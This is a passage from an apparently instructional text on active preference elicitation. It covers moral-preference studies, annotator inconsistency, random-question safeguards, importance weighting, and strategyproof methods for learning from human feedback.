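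The advantage comes from matching each question to the right expert. Suppose a doctor and a lawyer assess a language model's replies to medical and legal questions. Both have the same underlying utility, but each person's answers depend on it four times as strongly in their own field as in the other. For two replies of nearly equal quality, the Fisher information of an answer is then 16 times as high in the annotator's own field. Sending every question to the right expert takes just over half as many answers as assigning questions at random. If half the questions were legal, using only the doctor would be no better than random assignment.

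If the goal is instead a result that everyone accepts, the learner should first question the people who are hardest to satisfy. Choo and colleagues show that a good guess about who these people are reduces the number of questions, because the others rarely object to a lottery that satisfies the strictest people. If the guess is bad, the method still matches the worst-case guarantee of the version without a guess, up to a constant factor.

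Selecting annotators for consistency is reasonable when they want the same thing and differ only in expertise. When they want different things, selecting for consistency gives more influence to people with firm views. Suppose 60% of a tenants' association care most about rent and answer consistently, while the other 40% care most about quiet but find noise hard to judge from a description. A learner that seeks the most informative answers will mostly ask the first group, and a single utility fitted to those answers will largely reflect that group's priorities. To avoid this, the association could fix each group's weight in advance and let the learner choose people and questions only within each group. The learner would then need to ask more questions per person in the second group to learn both groups' preferences equally well.

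## When do chosen questions mislead?

When a learner chooses its own questions, a wrong assumption about the person affects both the data it collects and the conclusions it draws. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested three common assumptions in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*: that preferences are stable, that they belong to the class of rules the learner considers, and that answers contain little noise.

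### Simulated moral preferences

The simulated people compared pairs of cases, such as two patients who need the same kidney. Each case had 3 to 15 features, usually scored from 1 to 10, and most of the simulated people had linear utilities with random weights. Keswani and colleagues fitted a linear rule to each simulated person's answers to 5 to 50 questions, then used it to predict 1,000 new comparisons. They averaged the results over 50 simulated people per setting.

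They compared random questions with two active methods. The near-tie method asked about the pair closest to a predicted tie, and the Bayesian method asked the question with the highest expected information gain. Both methods chose each question from 1,000 random pairs. When all three assumptions held, both methods led to better predictions than random questions in every case. The table shows what happened when an assumption failed.

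| Departure from the assumptions | Active questions did better | Active questions did no better, or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Weights change once, after 10, 20 or 30 questions | Small changes; often with five features (Bayesian method) | Often with ten features and a late change |
| The person follows if–then rules | Many features, but only slightly (Bayesian method) | Few features |
| The weight of one feature depends on another | Few such interactions | Many interactions |
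| The person uses features the learner can't see | Few missing features | Many missing features |
| Noise in each utility difference | Bayesian method, even with strong noise | Near-tie method with strong noise |
| Weights vary from question to question | Very small variation | Almost every other level |

The earlier search for a tenant's weight on cheapness shows why a late change of mind does so much damage. Five answers narrowed the weight to between 0.281 and 0.313. If her weight then rises to 0.5, every later question still tests a value inside the old range. She picks the cheaper flat each time, and the learner settles on 0.313. Random questions would keep testing values near 0.5.

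The last two rows of the table differ in how much noise they have. Keswani and colleagues set the strength of both kinds of noise with a parameter σ. By a rough calculation for five features, σ = 1 reverses about 6% of answers to random pairs when the noise is in the utility difference, but about 20% when it is in the weights. The poor results in the last row may therefore be partly due to stronger noise.

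### Do people give the same answer twice?

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. Participants made 60 comparisons in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six comparisons appeared in every session, with the patients and features reordered. In the larger of the two studies, the 52 people analysed gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three repeated pairs with an obvious choice, but departed from it 12–14% of the time on the three controversial pairs.

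These figures count only how often a person departs from their more common answer, so two answers from the same person to the same question differ more often than that. After accounting for variation between participants, two answers from the same person to the same controversial pair differed about 20% of the time.

Haste doesn't seem to be why people answer inconsistently. On one controversial pair of patients, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. People were less consistent when a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their answers gave the two patients similar utilities.

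Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, compared with 73% for models of two different people. Much of the disagreement comes from fitting each model to so few answers. When the answers to the same questions came from a fixed rule instead of a person, the models still agreed on only 89% of pairs.

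A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found similar rates. It analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions, and they departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time on average. People answered less consistently when pairs involved more trade-offs. Models built with one common method had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since no model can predict an answer that varies at random.

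Some participants came to rely more heavily on a single feature. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. A designer would want to ignore a change caused by tiredness and follow one caused by better self-understanding, but Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone don't show the cause.

People can be even less consistent about language model replies. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of replies twice, three days apart, and preferred the same reply both times in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% when they had first called one reply "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes that the same person rarely rates the same reply twice in widely used feedback datasets, so developers can't measure this inconsistency in them.

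### Close calls

An active learner often asks about nearly equal options, so the answers it gets should be less consistent than answers to random questions. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone asked twice about two options that differ by 4 units of utility changes their answer 3.5% of the time, compared with 47% when the difference is 0.5. Boerstler and colleagues describe this inconsistency as a serious challenge, because the hard cases are also the most informative about where a person's preference switches from one option to the other.

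Small biases also matter most when two options are almost equally good. Suppose a tenant slightly favours whichever flat she sees first, as if it had an extra 0.3 units of utility. This raises her chance of choosing the first flat from 98.2% to 98.7% when it is 4 units better, but from 50% to 57% when the two flats are equally good. If the learner searches for a tie and always shows the larger flat first, it will settle on a pair in which the larger flat is 0.3 units worse. Collecting more answers doesn't correct this error, but showing the flats in random order does. Both kidney studies presented their patients in random order.

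Another possible remedy is to let people say they can't decide. If a tenant is undecided whenever an extra 10 m² costs between £45 and £55, the learner can search for both limits and take the midpoint, £50, as her exchange rate. She no longer has to make the almost random choices near £50. However, near each limit, it is hard for her to tell whether she has a preference or is undecided.

Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only 59% of their slight preferences, even though they could answer "about the same". The study therefore tested its models only on strong preferences, which left 291 of 821 judgments. This makes the test data more reliable but removes the answers closest to the boundary.

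Being undecided also means something different in moral cases. Boerstler and colleagues point out that two patients care which of them is chosen even if the person choosing is indifferent. A policy still needs a defensible way to choose between them.

### A veto that the learner never finds

Suppose a tenant refuses any commute of more than an hour but doesn't care how long a shorter one is. If only one of two flats is within an hour of work, she takes that flat. Otherwise she takes the cheaper one. The learner assumes a linear utility with one weight for rent and one for commuting time, and no weights can describe her choices.

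Under a linear utility, only the difference between two commutes matters, so comparing 20 minutes with 40 tests the same thing as comparing 50 with 70. The learner uses 20 and 40 throughout. It asks whether the tenant would accept the longer commute to save £64 a month, then £32, and keeps halving the amount down to £1. She says yes every time, so after seven answers the learner concludes that she would accept 20 more minutes of commuting for less than £1 a month.

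All seven answers fit the model, so nothing prompts the learner to ask about a 70-minute commute. It will recommend a flat 90 minutes away over one 30 minutes away if the farther one is £5 cheaper.

If commutes on the market are spread evenly between 0 and 120 minutes and are unrelated to rent, this rule is wrong on a quarter of random pairs. Half the pairs contain exactly one flat within an hour of work, and in half of those the other flat is cheaper. The best linear rule is wrong on about 14% of pairs, and a learner that minimised its mistakes on enough random pairs would come close to that.

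The simulated people who followed if–then rules had preferences of this kind. Active questions did less harm in their case than in this example, perhaps because the learner picked them from a varied set of random pairs. Keswani and colleagues also cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who argued that the weight of one moral consideration can depend on the others. If so, a weighted sum can be the wrong model even for someone with no vetoes.

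### Safeguards that use random questions

A designer can test the learned rule on random pairs that the learner hasn't used. In the commuting example, the chance that 20 random pairs reveal no mistake is 0.3%. As with the 59 tenants in the previous section, if 59 random answers all agree with the rule, the designer can be 95% confident that it is wrong about no more than 5% of pairs, whatever the number of features or the concept class.

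For a limit of 1%, the test takes 299 answers, the same number needed to learn a threshold on a line from random cases in an earlier section. A designer who insists on this test therefore loses the reduction from 1/ε to log(1/ε), even if the learner needs only a few questions. But the number of test answers doesn't grow with the number of features, so chosen questions can still save many answers when there are many features.

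People sometimes contradict even a correct model of their preferences. Asking each test question twice helps to distinguish inconsistent answers from a wrong model. If the tenant gives the same answer both times and the model predicts the other, the model is probably wrong. A designer who surveys 100 tenants can also ask each of them six random questions. The 600 answers test the method as a whole, though they don't show whether any one tenant's model is accurate.

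A learner can also mix random questions in with the chosen ones. If one question in five is random, a search that needs 20 chosen questions takes 25 in total. In the commuting example, there is a 76% chance that at least one of the five random answers contradicts the learned rule. But if the learner counts all 25 answers equally, the 20 chosen ones may outweigh any that contradict the rule.

*Importance weighting* corrects for this imbalance. Each answer's weight is the probability that random sampling would pick its question, divided by the probability that the learner would pick it. Questions the learner favored count for less, and the weighted share of mistakes estimates the error on random pairs. The learner must have some chance of picking every pair, so the method fails if it always asks its top-ranked question. Questions it was very unlikely to ask get very large weights, which makes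 the estimate unstable. Choosing one question in five at random keeps every weight at or below 5.

With enough answers, weighting would bring the commuting learner close to the 14% error of the best linear rule. To get below 14%, the learner needs a class of rules that includes vetoes. Keswani and colleagues suggest allowing features to interact or combining linear rules with decision trees, but say it is still hard to choose questions efficiently for such a broad class. For preferences that change, they suggest ignoring some early answers or giving recent ones more weight. That would help if a tenant has reconsidered, but would increase the error if the tenant is getting tired.

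### Reusing the answers

Zhang and Conitzer give another reason to prefer random cases. An active learner's questions depend on its concept class, so other researchers can't simply reuse the answers to fit a different class.

In the hospital example, the learner found the officer's list of required features by showing her the ten requests that each lack one feature. Suppose instead that she accepts any request with at least eight of the ten features. She accepts all ten requests, and the learner concludes that no feature is required. A researcher who later suspects the eight-feature rule can't confirm it from these answers, because every request shown had nine features. Random requests would include some with fewer than eight features, if such requests are at all common.

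With random cases, allowing for more classes of rules takes few extra labels. For one class of 1,024 rules, 199 labelled requests were enough. For ten such classes together, the same formula gives 245, provided that one of the classes contains the true rule and nobody chose the classes by looking at the answers. If a designer could list all ten classes in advance, as few as 14 answers to perfectly chosen yes/no questions might be enough. But those answers may be of little use for an eleventh class that someone thinks of later.

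Most comparisons in the kidney studies were random, so Boerstler and colleagues could fit both linear and nonlinear models to the same answers.

### Answers that steer the outcome

So far, we have assumed that people try to answer honestly. When their answers affect later questions, they may gain by lying. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) gives examples from economics experiments, which pay people according to their choices.

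Suppose a participant thinks there is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. In each of two questions, he spends $1 on either rain tickets, which pay $1 each if it rains, or dry tickets, which pay $1 each if it stays dry. The experimenter then pays out one of his two choices at random. In the first question, both kinds of ticket cost $1. If he buys dry tickets, the learner tests how confident he is by raising their price to $1.33 and cutting the price of rain tickets to $0.67. If he buys rain tickets, the learner swaps those two prices.

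Honest choices earn him 61.25 cents on average. If he lies by buying the rain ticket first, he can buy cheap dry tickets in the second question and earn 67.5 cents. With random or fixed questions, his first choice wouldn't affect the second question, and the lie would only cost him money.

Echenique and Prasad prove that a learner can sometimes remove this incentive without asking many more questions. To find the sure payment that someone values as much as a lottery, they pay the person based only on the final decision, so that answering honestly is the best strategy. Binary search then still works with on the order of log(1/ε) questions. They also give an algorithm for learning someone's beliefs about n possible events. It limits the gain from lying to any chosen amount and is almost as fast as methods that ignore incentives. For more general preferences, their method is an exhaustive search,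 which can take exponentially many questions.

Random questions don't remove the incentive to lie when the answers decide a policy for a group. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that annotators can gain by misreporting when a pooled utility ranks options by Borda count. In the housing association's choice, for example, the pooled utility ranked design B first, although 55% of tenants preferred A. If about two-thirds of A's supporters claim to prefer C to B, B's score falls below A's and A wins.

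Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study groups whose members answer fixed sets of comparisons. They prove that with one existing method, a single strategic person can make the learned policy almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case, even with unlimited data. The person does this by exaggerating a preference about a feature nobody really cares about.

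Under a *strategyproof* method, no one can gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any such method for a group of N people achieves at most 1/N of the best possible average utility in the worst case. A classic voting theorem shows that a strategyproof method must either always follow the same person or always choose between the same two options.

They avoid this limit by assuming that a policy can adjust every feature independently and by accepting a small incentive to lie. Their method estimates each person's weights separately and takes the median for each feature. Suppose three tenants weight quiet at 1, 2 and 6. If the third claims 60, the average rises from 3 to 21, but the median stays at 2. The method also allows for estimation error, using the same kind of pessimism as Zhu and colleagues' method.

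The bound on what someone can gain by lying shrinks as 1/√q, where q is the number of answers per person. Chosen questions could give accurate weights with fewer answers, but the proof covers only questions fixed in advance. If the questions depended on earlier answers, people could again lie to influence later questions.
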